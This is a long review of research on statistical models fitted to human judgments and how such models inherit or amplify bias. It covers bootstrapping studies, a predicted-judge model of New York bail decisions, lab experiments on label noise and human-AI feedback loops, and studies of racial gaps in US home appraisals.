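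In these five tasks, an organisation worried about biased experts could have replaced the experts' weights with equal ones and lost no accuracy. Equal weights would also remove any excess weight the experts gave a cue because of the group it suggested. But people would still have chosen the cues, and a cue that measures one group unfairly would stay unfair at any weight.

### How large the gain is, and where it fails

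*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgments. Average validity was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models. The models' advantage was larger when the truth was more predictable, when the judges were less consistent or less experienced, and when the experimenter supplied the cues instead of leaving judges to work them out. It was smaller when judges could learn from practice.

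The 0.09 difference probably overstates the models' advantage. More than 200 of the tasks were laboratory exercises, and where a paper gave no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth often had to assume it was zero, which means assuming the judges had no insight beyond the weighted sum. They also calculated the models' validity from the equation instead of testing the models on new cases.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) looked at tasks closer to working conditions and excluded studies that gave the judges feedback. Across 35 studies and 52 tasks, the models' validity was higher than the judges' by an average of 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The gain was 0.14 in psychology, 0.11 in education, 0.02 in business and zero in medicine. It was 0.12 for models of novices and 0.03 for models of experts.

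The model did worse than the judges in about a fifth of the tasks. The largest shortfalls came from one study in which clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests, where the models did worse by 0.14 to 0.19. Models also did worse than managers predicting which life insurance salespeople would succeed (by 0.08), polygraph examiners (0.06) and doctors deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant (0.05). Models and forecasters tied in four weather-forecasting tasks.

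These differences between fields are not robust. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of 44 tasks for measurement error and similar problems, the average gain rose from 0.07 to 0.23, and medicine went from almost no gain to the largest of any field, at 0.35. In this subset, the gain was larger for experts than for novices both before the correction (0.13 against 0.02) and after it (0.22 against 0.17), whereas across all 52 tasks it was larger for novices. They found no clear evidence that the models' success depends on the field or on expertise.

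Some models may fail to beat their judges because of how the researcher built them. Dawes describes a study by Libby in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and their models 72%. Goldberg noticed that several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled them and fitted the models again, 72% of the models were more accurate than their loan officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than both the officers and the models.

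A more recent experiment shows how fitting a model to people's judgments can help when they know little about the subject. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 people in the United States to forecast the average high temperature for each month in three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. Half the participants could first see the temperatures of an American city of their choice. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each set of 12 forecasts and used the curve in place of the forecasts.

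The curves reduced the average error by 0.75°F for people working alone, whose average error was 16.1°F, and by 0.63°F for people with the extra help, whose average error was 12.7°F. Forecasts improved most for the southern cities and did not clearly improve for the American ones. A simpler method, replacing each forecast with the average of the forecasts for the previous and following months, worked about as well.

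Smoothing could not correct a mistaken idea of the climate. Hardy and colleagues suspected that some participants didn't know that the seasons are reversed south of the equator. If someone forecasts a hot July in Sydney, the fitted curve will also have a hot July. Even with the extra help and the smoothing, the average error for southern cities was more than 14°F.

### What fitting does to a judge's bias

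A statistical model of a judge will reproduce a prejudice that the judge applies consistently. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges share misconceptions about some piece of information and weight it wrongly, a model of them will too. They were not discussing discrimination, but their argument applies to any systematic error, including a penalty for belonging to a group.

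Suppose a fair formula would score job applicants with a standard deviation of 10 points and a validity of 0.50. Half the applicants belong to group B and are as well qualified as the rest. A judge follows the formula but takes 5 points off everyone in B and makes random errors with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The judge's validity is 0.39. A regression that predicts the judge's scores and includes group membership removes the random errors and raises validity to 0.49, but it still takes 5 points off everyone in B. Removing the penalty as well would raise validity only to 0.50.

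Bootstrapping can therefore make judgments considerably more accurate while the model inherits all of the bias. Anyone who looked only at validity would hardly notice the 5-point penalty. The penalty also matters more once the model removes the judge's random errors, because the scores are less spread out, so a fixed cutoff can produce a wider gap in decisions than the judge did.

The regression keeps the penalty because its inputs identify who belongs to B. If the inputs contained neither group membership nor any proxy for it, the regression would drop the penalty along with the random errors. Bootstrapping therefore keeps the part of a judge's bias that can be predicted from the recorded cues.

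None of the studies described so far measured this. Goldberg's clinicians saw only questionnaire scores, and neither that study nor Dawes's comparison reports errors separately for men and women or for racial groups. Both meta-analyses use correlations across all cases, which can rise while the gap between groups stays the same. The benchmark was often also a human judgment, such as a hospital diagnosis in Goldberg's study and professors' opinions of their students in one of Dawes's tasks. If the professors had shared the admissions committee's prejudices, a prejudiced formula would have looked more accurate.

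### The predicted judge in New York bail cases

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to courtroom judges. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant won't return to court. The data covered 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them.

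Kleinberg and colleagues trained two models on the same kinds of information, such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal record, using a method that combines many small decision trees. One model learned from an outcome label, whether a released defendant missed a court date. The other, which they call the "predicted judge", learned from a decision label, whether the judge released the defendant, and used no data on what defendants did after their release.

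To deal with selective labels when testing the models, the researchers relied on cases reaching judges almost at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They began with the people whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, and whose behaviour was therefore on record. They then simulated jailing more of them, starting with those most likely to be jailed according to the predicted judge, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. They did the same with the outcome model, starting with the defendants at highest predicted risk.

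| Judges, compared with the most lenient fifth | Extra defendants jailed (percentage points) | Fall in missed court dates: real judges | Predicted judge | Outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Middle fifth | 9.6 | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Second strictest fifth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

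At every level of strictness, the predicted judge prevented more missed court dates than the real judges did while jailing the same number of people. Its improvement was between a third and a half as large as the outcome model's. The rest of the outcome model's advantage came from learning what defendants did, which a model trained only on the judges' decisions can't learn.

The predicted judge learned from many judges, so it might have done better than real judges by averaging their opinions, as Goldberg's panel did. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by fitting a separate model to each of the seven judges with the most cases. Each of these models also did better than the real judges. The predicted judge also did better than real judges in a second dataset of 151,461 people charged with serious crimes in 40 large urban counties.

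Judges see things that are not in the records, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. If they had used this information well, a model without it should have done worse. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that this information mostly added noise. In the theory of bias reversal, officials use unrecorded information to select people who really are riskier or more promising. If New York judges' unrecorded impressions were mostly noise, there is less reason to expect a reversal in models trained on their decisions.

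The study built a model of the judges but gives no racial breakdown of the people that model would have jailed, so it did not test whether the model inherits racial bias. It gives a breakdown only for the outcome model, in a simulation that jailed as many defendants as the judges did, choosing those with the highest predicted risk. The simulation used similar released defendants to estimate how those jailed by the judges would have behaved if released. Missed court dates fell by 24.7%. The Black share of the people in jail rose from 57.3% to 59.8% and the Hispanic share fell from 31.6% to 30.2%, although the model did not use race or ethnicity as an input. Together, the two groups made up 90.1% of the people jailed in the simulation, 88.9% of those jailed by the judges and 82.0% of all defendants.

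Kleinberg and colleagues call these changes very small and found that preventing them barely affected the reduction in missed court dates. When they capped the number of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail at the judges' figures, missed court dates still fell by 24.6%. When they required equal release rates for every racial group, which lowered the combined Black and Hispanic share of the jail population to 82.0%, missed court dates fell by 23.0%.

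## Laboratory experiments with a known bias in the labels

In a laboratory, researchers can build the cases themselves, so they know the right answers and can measure the bias in people's answers exactly before training a model on them. They can't do this for the New York bail judges, because nobody knows the right answer for every case the judges decided.

### A network trained on slightly biased answers

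In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people to each judge 100 sets of 12 faces as "more sad" or "more happy". Each set appeared for half a second. The faces came from a series of 50 that changed gradually from sad to happy, so the researchers could calculate whether a set was sadder or happier than the midpoint. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The bias was largest in the first of four blocks, when they answered "more sad" 57% of the time, compared with 52% after that.

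The researchers then trained a neural network on the 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, half of them sad. It answered "sad" for 65% of them, and networks with other designs gave similar results. To find out why, they trained the network again on three other sets of labels. In the table, bias is the percentage of "sad" answers minus 50.

| Training labels | Correct labels | Bias in the labels | Network's correct answers | Bias in the network |
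|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct labels with a 3% bias | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random labels with a 3% bias | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

Three of the label sets had the same 3-point bias but different amounts of noise. The network's bias increased with the noise, from 3 points with the least noisy labels to 50 with the noisiest.

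The network trained on people's answers was five times as biased as the people but slightly more accurate, as models of judges often are. The totals imply that the participants called about 66% of the sad sets and 40% of the happy sets "sad". The network did so for about 81% and 49%. It therefore made far fewer mistakes than people on sad sets but more on happy ones.

### Why noise turns a small bias into a large one

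Suppose that nothing in an image helps to predict its label, and that 53 of every 100 labels are "sad" and the other 47 are "happy". A model that always answers "sad" matches 53 of the 100, while one that answers "sad" at random 53% of the time matches about 50, because 0.53² + 0.47² is roughly 0.50. Always answering "sad" therefore makes the fewest errors, but it increases the bias from 3 percentage points to 50. With the random labels, Glickman and Sharot's network answered "sad" for every set and matched 53% of the labels.

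If a model instead reported probabilities from the same labels, its best estimate for every image would be 0.53, which is only 3 percentage points too high. Converting that estimate into a yes or a no increases the bias.

The same conversion can also remove a bias. If 3% of all labels are happy sets wrongly marked "sad", then 94% of the labels on happy sets are still right. A model that can recognise a happy set makes the fewest errors by always calling it "happy", and the bias disappears. In other words, a forced choice rounds each share of labels to zero or 100%. Among cases the model can't tell apart, a wrong answer spreads to all of them if it has a majority and vanishes if it doesn't. (Glickman and Sharot's network kept its 3-point bias in this situation, but 3 points is only nine of the 300 test sets.)

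Most real tasks fall between useless images and perfectly clear ones. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived a formula for such cases. It assumes that the inputs follow bell curves, that they are independent of each other within each class, and that the classifier makes as few errors as possible. If p is the share of the commoner label and D is the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, the classifier predicts the commoner label too often by

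1 − p − (1 − p)·Φ(β + D/2) − p·Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With p = 0.53 and D = 1, such a classifier would match 69% of the labels, as Glickman and Sharot's network did with the participants' answers. The formula then gives an excess of 0.024, so the classifier would answer "sad" about 55% of the time.

The network answered "sad" 65% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 71%. Either face images don't fit the formula's assumptions or the network answered "sad" more often than minimising errors required. Leino and colleagues found one way training can produce this kind of excess. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains most networks, gives too much weight to weak clues when training examples are scarce. If most of the weak clues point to one answer, the model predicts that answer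 too often, even when the labels are split evenly. This excess can be removed without reducing accuracy. Leino and colleagues removed 95% of the bias in the predictions of a network that predicted whether people would label a face "attractive" by deleting such clues from it.

The strength of these effects in real decisions depends on how noisy those decisions are. Glickman and Sharot's participants saw each set of faces for half a second and were wrong 37% of the time. Appraisers and recruiters have more time and information, so we can't infer from the face experiment how much a model trained on their decisions would amplify their bias.

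### How much depends on forcing an answer

*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) proves that choosing the most likely answer can amplify bias even when a model's probabilities are calibrated (for example, 70% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.7 are positive). The amplification is greatest when the inputs carry no information and zero when the model is perfect. Between these extremes, it can't exceed the model's average error.

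Among 6.4 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, a commercial file that guesses American voters' race counted 28% fewer Black voters than had identified themselves as Black. Errors in the file's predicted probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of the shortfall, and assigning each voter the most likely race accounted for the other 11.9.

Dong and colleagues corrected for the forced choice by assigning races so that the totals matched the sum of the model's probabilities. This removed the 11.9 points and lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.1%. Drawing each voter's race at random according to the probabilities also matched the totals, but accuracy fell to 77.6%. Neither method changes the faulty probabilities themselves.

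Moving a cutoff can have a similar effect. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) examined a model that labels people and objects in photographs. It predicted "man" for 75.6% of images when the true figure was 71.2%. Changing the cutoffs to match predictions to the expected rates reduced measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that the same kind of adjustment almost eliminated amplification in networks with up to 90% of their connections removed.

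However, some models give yes-or-no answers without amplifying the bias. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, took photographs labelled "animal" or "object" and relabelled 30% of the cats as "object". A classifier that minimised errors would still call every cat an animal, because 70% of the cats were labelled that way. But when they trained a network until it matched every training label, including the wrong ones, it inherited the error rate and called roughly 30% of new cats objects. A network whose training was stopped earlier did not reproduce the error rate. Glickman and Sharot's network evidently hadn't memorised its random labels in this way, or it would have answered "sad" about 53% of the time.

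### From a biased answer to a biased gap

The bias in the face experiment favoured one answer rather than a group of people, but a cutoff can also widen a gap between groups. In Rambachan and Roth's setting, a cutoff of 0.5 on predicted hiring widened a 25-point gap between two groups to 100 points.

A model that predicts scores can't amplify the bias if it estimates the labels perfectly. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers labels that raise men's scores by b and lower women's by b, which adds a gender gap of 2b. The gap added to the model's predictions is 2b multiplied by the difference between the probability that an applicant is a man given male features and the same probability given female features. That difference is at most 1, so the model inherits at most the whole added gap, and it inherits none if its inputs don't reveal gender.

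In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created two artificial groups by inverting some images in standard collections. They left the labels correct but made inverted images more likely to have one label than the other. Networks trained on images with this partial link consistently made it stronger in their predictions than it was in the data, while networks trained without a link showed no amplification. Networks with very limited capacity and very large networks both amplified the bias more than medium-capacity ones. The limited networks apparently did so because they relied on inversion, which is easy to recognise. When the group was harder to recognise than the correct label, networks reduced the bias early in training.

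The labels in these experiments were correct, so the experiments tested how networks use a link between group and label, not how networks respond to prejudiced labels, although training works the same way in both cases.

Recent studies report amplification in data about people. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that a simple statistical model trained on the COMPAS dataset, which researchers use to study predictions of reoffending, increased the dataset's racial disparity by about 21%. The measure compares how often each group receives a given prediction, so it partly depends on where the cutoff is set. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) examines automated scoring of students' work, where the gap between groups widens if the model gives undeserved high scores mostly to fluent English speakers and undeserved low scores mostly to students still learning English. Ordinary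 training encourages this because it minimises average error, and a small group contributes little to that average. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) similarly show mathematically that gradient descent can learn the majority's traits first and need considerably more training to learn the minority's.

Both the COMPAS study and the scoring study compare the model with its training labels, which may be wrong. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) also had gold-standard labels for comparison. Its models outlined structures in medical images and did worse on younger patients. The age gap was 0.056 when measured with the biased labels, 40% larger than the 0.040 measured with the gold-standard labels. Training on the biased labels made the real gap worse, even though the training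 set was balanced by age.

More data from the disadvantaged group doesn't necessarily help. Ceccon and colleagues flipped some of that group's labels and found that leaving the group out of the training set was sometimes better for its members than including them with mildly biased labels.

### When people see the model's answers

Glickman and Sharot then tested whether their network's bias spread back to people. Fifty new participants first judged 150 sets alone and answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. For the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed.

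The main result was that participants' first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, rose to 56.3% "sad" on average and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. The participants had learned to classify new faces more like the network did.

In a human-only version, people took the network's place. They saw 100 answers from the original participants, then judged ten new sets each. They answered "sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly more than the original 53%. Another 50 people saw this group's answers while doing the task, and their own rate of "sad" answers went from 50.6% to 51.5%, which could be chance.

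The two versions differed in how biased the answers were and in whether participants thought a machine had given them. Glickman and Sharot separated these factors by misleading some participants about the source of the answers. By the last block, "sad" answers had risen to 55.3% among people who believed the network's answers came from another person, and stood at 54.6% among those who believed human answers came from an AI. Both the answers and the belief about their source therefore contributed.

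In a second experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Working with an algorithm that overstated the percentage by 25 points on average raised their bias from 0.6 points to 2.7. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these effects last.

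Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of human forecasters with those of language models across categories of question. The correlation between them fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT's release to −0.28 afterwards, though it should have risen if people had been absorbing the models' biases. The kinds of questions may also have changed, so the fall doesn't rule out that the models influenced the forecasters. The high correlation before the release suggests that the models had picked up biases people already had.

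A loop can also form without changing anyone's mind, if a model's answers become labels for the next model. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied repeated training on a mixture of m new human labels and k model labels per round. They prove that if one round of training changes the bias by at most δ, the total amplification never exceeds δ(m + k)/m. This limit is 2δ with equal numbers of human and model labels, and 10δ with nine model labels for every human one. The proof assumes that people keep labelling as they did at the start, but Glickman and Sharot's participants changed how they labelled.

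### Asking for facts or for violations

Labels can also be systematically wrong because of the question the labelers answered. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned three things. The pet code, for instance, banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

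One group of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, answered three factual questions about each image or comment, such as whether a dog was large, without seeing the rule. If a worker answered yes to any of the questions, the researchers recorded a violation. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. The researchers used 2,000 images or comments for each rule, and 20 workers from each group judged each item.

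The two methods should logically agree, but the factual questions produced more violations under all four rules. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 38% of the meals, and to 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

Accumulated error could explain part of this difference. A worker who says yes by mistake 10% of the time on each of three questions will report at least one feature that isn't there for 27% of harmless items. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Telling the factual group what the features were for, such as clothes suitable for an office, did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of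 the doubt when their answer accuses someone of breaking a rule.

They then trained models on each kind of label and tested them on new items, using the direct judgments of violation as the correct answers. Under every rule, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and falsely reported violations more often. Accuracy fell by as much as it did from adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching to direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger language model.

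In a preliminary breakdown of the comments, the two models' rates of predicted violations differed by 13.5% for comments that mentioned men and 14.6% for those that mentioned women. The labels had differed by less than 8% across all comments, so training may have widened the difference, although the figures cover different sets of comments.

The experiment has no independent standard of truth like the calculated mood of a set of faces. The harsher models are wrong only if the workers who judged violations directly were right, and a school that wanted its meal policy applied literally might prefer the factual labels. The researchers also chose items that arguably had at least one banned feature. The two kinds of label would probably agree more often if most of the photographs or comments plainly complied with the rules.

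## Studies of racial gaps in human home appraisals

US lenders usually hire an appraiser to estimate a house's value before they finance it. The appraised value is a decision label, and researchers can compare it with benchmarks such as the price a buyer agreed to pay, a computer's estimate or a second appraiser's opinion of the same home. The racial gap they report ranges from less than 1% of a home's value to half of it, depending on the benchmark.

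### How an appraiser reaches a value

*Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods* (2024), by Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues at the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), describes how appraisers usually value a home. The appraiser usually visits the home and then looks for similar homes nearby that sold recently, called comparables. The FHFA oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy many American mortgages from lenders. They require at least three completed sales, and most reports use five or more. The appraiser adjusts the price of each comparable for its differences from the home. If a comparable sold for $310,000 but has a garage worth $15,000 that the home lacks, it counts as $295,000. The appraiser then weighs the adjusted prices and chooses one value, without a set formula.

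An appraiser has a lot of discretion over which comparable sales to use, how much to adjust them and which to trust most. The adjustments to a comparable sale add up to nearly 10% of the price on average.

The lender bases the loan on the appraised value or the contract price, whichever is lower. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $300,000 and the lender will finance 80%, or $240,000. If the appraisal is $285,000, the lender will finance only $228,000, and the buyer has to find another $12,000, negotiate a lower price or give up the house. An appraisal above the contract price changes little, so most research on purchases counts "low" appraisals, those below the contract price.

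What an appraiser knows about race depends on the type of loan. For a purchase, the appraiser sees the neighbourhood and usually the buyer's name, but rarely meets the buyer. When owners refinance, replacing their mortgage with a new one, the appraiser often meets them at home and has no contract price to refer to.

### Confirming the contract price

Grodzicki and colleagues studied 7.5 million purchase appraisals from 2015 to 2019. Professional standards require appraisers to know the contract price, and 99.99% said they had seen it. The appraisal exactly equaled the contract price in 28.6% of cases, was above it in 63.1% and was below it in 8.3%.

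The average price was about $357,000. If appraisers estimated values independently, with typical errors of 5% and rounding to the nearest thousand dollars, only about 2% of their estimates would match the price exactly, and roughly as many would fall below it as above it. The actual appraisals did not follow this pattern. Jackson (2024), in *Mind the Appraisal Gap*, concludes that some of the agreement between appraisals and contract prices probably comes from appraisers aiming at the contract price.

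Lenders choose and pay appraisers, and a low appraisal can stop a loan. In 2009 a new code of conduct restricted direct contact between lenders and appraisers. According to Grodzicki and colleagues, earlier research found fewer signs of inflated values afterward, but most of the improvement later faded.

Appraisers' bias towards confirming the sale price makes their appraisals less informative as training labels, even if it doesn't favour any racial group. When a buyer overpays and the appraiser confirms the price, the buyer's mistake becomes part of the label. The bias also makes agreement between appraisals and prices weak evidence that the appraisals are accurate.

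### Low appraisals by neighbourhood

Jackson uses "appraisal gap" for one home's appraised value compared with its contract price, but Freddie Mac's researchers use it for the difference between neighbourhoods in how often appraisals come in low.

Freddie Mac's first note on the subject, in 2021, compared raw averages. Appraisals were low for 7.4% of homes in majority-white neighbourhoods, 12.5% in majority-Black ones and 15.4% in majority-Latino ones, according to the note's figures as cited in *Faulty Foundations* (Lilien, 2022).

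Freddie Mac's *Racial & Ethnic Valuation Gaps in Home Purchase Appraisals* (2022) then tested whether differences in the houses, neighbourhoods or appraisers could explain the gap. It compared over 12 million appraisals from 2015 to 2020 by census tract, an area of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people. In white tracts, 7.3% of appraisals were low. The table shows how many percentage points higher the rate was in other tracts.

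| What the comparison holds constant | Black tracts | Latino tracts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| House, neighbourhood and date | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| The same, plus the appraiser and metropolitan area | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The last row compares appraisals by the same person in the same metropolitan area. A gap of 2.4 points means that homes in Black tracts were about a third more likely to get a low appraisal. The shortfalls differed less in size. Low appraisals in white tracts averaged 4.4% below the price, and those in Black tracts were a further 0.7 points (about $1,700) below after controls.

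Freddie Mac's researchers acknowledge that missing variables or a badly specified model could explain the remaining difference, and say more work is needed to find its cause.

Jackson, an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (a bank regulator), studied appraisals that lenders submitted to Fannie Mae from mid-2018 to 2020. In tracts with mostly minority residents, 12.7% of appraisals were low, compared with 7.7% in majority-white tracts. After controlling for 61 features of the property and for conditions in the tract and metropolitan area, the difference was 1.7 percentage points. It was 4.3 points between tracts with at least 80% minority residents and those with at most 20%.

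The buyer's race mattered less than the neighbourhood. Nationally, Black and Hispanic buyers received low appraisals more often than white buyers. But when Jackson compared buyers of similar homes in the same census tract, Black buyers were 0.5 percentage points less likely than white buyers to receive one, and Hispanic buyers 0.8 points less likely. The national gap seems to arise because minority buyers more often buy in tracts where low appraisals are common.

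A coarser comparison, within metropolitan areas, gave a different result for majority-minority neighbourhoods. There, Black buyers were about 0.9 percentage points more likely than white buyers to get a low appraisal. Jackson's paper describes minority buyers in these neighbourhoods as nearly twice as likely to get one, but that overstates the estimates. Buying in such a neighbourhood adds 1.3 points to a white buyer's risk of a low appraisal, and only this added risk nearly doubles for minority buyers.

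Jackson warns that the results are not evidence of discrimination, because they do not identify a cause. The results also rest on the assumption that the contract price is the home's true value.

Grodzicki and colleagues tried to estimate how much a neighbourhood's racial makeup itself affects appraisals. In the raw data, low appraisals were 5.4 percentage points more common in a tract that was half Black than in one with no Black residents. Controls for the property, comparables, appraiser, neighbourhood and market reduced this difference to 1.9 points. The researchers then used only the part of a tract's present racial makeup that its 1970 census figures predict, reasoning that segregation often dates from 1970 but an appraiser's unrecorded concerns, such as a recent local fall in demand, are unlikely to. The difference fell to 1.1 points, still a 13% increase in the rate of low appraisals.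 This estimate would be wrong if something else that has persisted since 1970 also makes those neighbourhoods harder to appraise.

The effect largely disappeared when appraisers had worked in the neighbourhood before, or when other appraisers had recently valued many homes there. An appraiser's general experience made little difference. Grodzicki and colleagues conclude that appraisers may be using race as a substitute for local knowledge, a practice economists call statistical discrimination. If appraisers simply disliked Black neighbourhoods, which would be the taste-based discrimination in Rambachan and Roth's model, the effect should not fade with familiarity.

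### Overbidding, old sales and thin markets

Edward Pinto and Tobias Peter of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, are the best-known critics of these findings. They do not dispute the raw figures, and their own estimate of the gap for Black tracts, 5.2 points, was almost the same as in Freddie Mac's first note. But they attribute the gap to buyers. Loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) often go to first-time buyers with lower credit scores, who may negotiate badly and pay too much. If such buyers are more common in minority neighbourhoods, accurate appraisers will report values below the price more often there. Pinto and Peter also point to sellers who raise the price and then return some of it, for example by paying the buyer's closing costs.

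Researchers have tested both explanations. Jackson subtracted the seller's contribution from the price and controlled for the share of FHA loans in the tract. Low appraisals were more common in tracts with more FHA loans, but the 1.7-point difference remained after this adjustment. Freddie Mac's researchers left the FHA share out of their main analysis because it predicted whether a tract was Black much better than it predicted low appraisals, so controlling for it could have hidden a racial effect. Their main conclusions held both when they included the FHA share and when they dropped all FHA appraisals.

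Rising prices could contribute too. If a comparable home sold for $300,000 six months ago and prices have since risen 1% a month, it would sell for about $318,000 today. An appraiser who ignores the rise will undervalue the home being appraised. In FHFA's *Underutilization of Appraisal Time Adjustments*, the annual rate of low appraisals stayed between 7% and 9% from 2013 to 2020, then jumped to 15% in 2021, when prices were rising quickly.

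Appraisers use time adjustments to account for market price changes since a comparable home sold. In *Underappraisal Disparities and Time Adjustments to Comparable Sales Prices in Mortgage Appraisals*, Doerner and Susin (2024) concluded that appraisers underuse these adjustments in majority-Black and majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods. The Appraisal Institute, a professional association of appraisers, responded in *Time Adjustment Research Contains Multiple Flaws* (2024), rejecting the study as a misrepresentation of how appraisers work.

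Appraisals may be less precise where few homes sell, which could produce a gap even if appraisers were unbiased on average. Suppose appraisers' private estimates scatter around the contract price with a standard deviation of 5%, and they report the contract price unless their estimate is more than 7% below it. About 8% of appraisals will then fall below the contract price, which is close to the real figure. In a given neighbourhood, that rate rises to 11.5% if appraisers lower their estimates for every home by 1%, and to 12% if their estimates are unbiased but have a standard deviation of 6%. A difference of a few percentage points can therefore come from either a small bias or slightly less precise estimates.

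The evidence on whether appraisers have worse information in minority neighbourhoods is mixed. Jackson found that comparables there were about a tenth of a mile farther from the home being appraised, even after controls. Freddie Mac's researchers found no difference in distance after controlling for other factors. Grodzicki and colleagues also found fewer appraisals above the price in Black neighbourhoods, and interpreted this as a general downward shift in appraisals. More noise in appraisers' private estimates could have the same effect if those estimates are slightly above the price on average.

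### Appraisals compared with automated estimates

Refinance appraisals show more clearly how appraisers treat owners, because the appraiser and owner often meet. But refinancing involves no contract price, so researchers need another benchmark. Some use an automated valuation model (AVM), which estimates a home's price from property records and past sales.

*Appraising the Appraisal* (Williamson and Palim, 2022) compared 1.8 million refinance appraisals from 2019 and 2020 with valuations from two of Fannie Mae's AVMs. The table shows the median difference between the appraised and modeled values, and how often they differed by at least 10%.

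| Owner and neighbourhood | Difference from first model | Difference from second model | Appraisal at least 10% higher | Appraisal at least 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black owner, majority-white | −0.58% | −0.39% | 10% | 12% |
| White owner, majority-white | +0.42% | +0.65% | 16% | 12% |
| Black owner, majority-Black | −0.25% | −0.63% | 13% | 14% |
| White owner, majority-Black | +1.84% | +0.63% | 23% | 12% |

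The medians differed by 1 or 2 percentage points between Black and white owners in the same type of neighbourhood. Very low appraisals were about equally common in all four groups. The largest difference was in very high appraisals, which white owners received more often, especially in majority-Black neighbourhoods.

Williamson and Palim say that gentrification might explain some of this. If white owners in Black neighbourhoods have more often renovated, an appraiser will see the new kitchen, but it may be missing from the older records a model relies on. But they also found signs that appraisers made mistakes. When Fannie Mae's software flagged white owners' appraisals in these neighbourhoods as too high, the most common reason was that the appraiser had chosen comparables from outside the immediate area although closer ones were available.

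The benchmark may contain appraisers' bias, because Fannie Mae built the models from a database of more than 54 million appraisals. If appraisers have long undervalued a neighbourhood and the models have learned to do the same, the difference between an appraisal and a model's estimate will not reveal the discount they share. The comparison is better suited to detecting differences between owners in the same neighbourhood.

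*Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Valuation?* (Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues, 2022) used older data and an AVM from another company. It examined over 220,000 homes that owners refinanced between 2000 and 2007 through New Century, a large lender to people with weak credit. Appraisals averaged 9% above the automated estimates. After controls for property type, postcode, year and the individual appraiser, the ratio of appraisal to estimate was 0.9 percentage points lower for Black owners than for white owners, and 0.7 points lower for Hispanic owners. For a Black owner, the difference is about $2,300 on a home that would be appraised at $278,000 for a white owner.

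The controls did not include the home's condition. If owners with less money put off repairs, an appraiser who saw the damage would report a lower value than a model without data on it, and the same gap would appear without any bias. However, the refinancing data cover only completed loans, so they leave out owners whose appraisals were too low to get one, which could make the gap look smaller than it was.

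The size of the gap also depends on the AVM. Ambrose and colleagues found signs that the AVM undervalued minority-owned homes, and correcting for this raised their estimates to 3.6 points for Black owners and 2 points for Hispanic owners. Their draft from six months earlier suggested that the corrected gaps might be as large as 2.6 and 1.1 points, so the correction is sensitive to the method.

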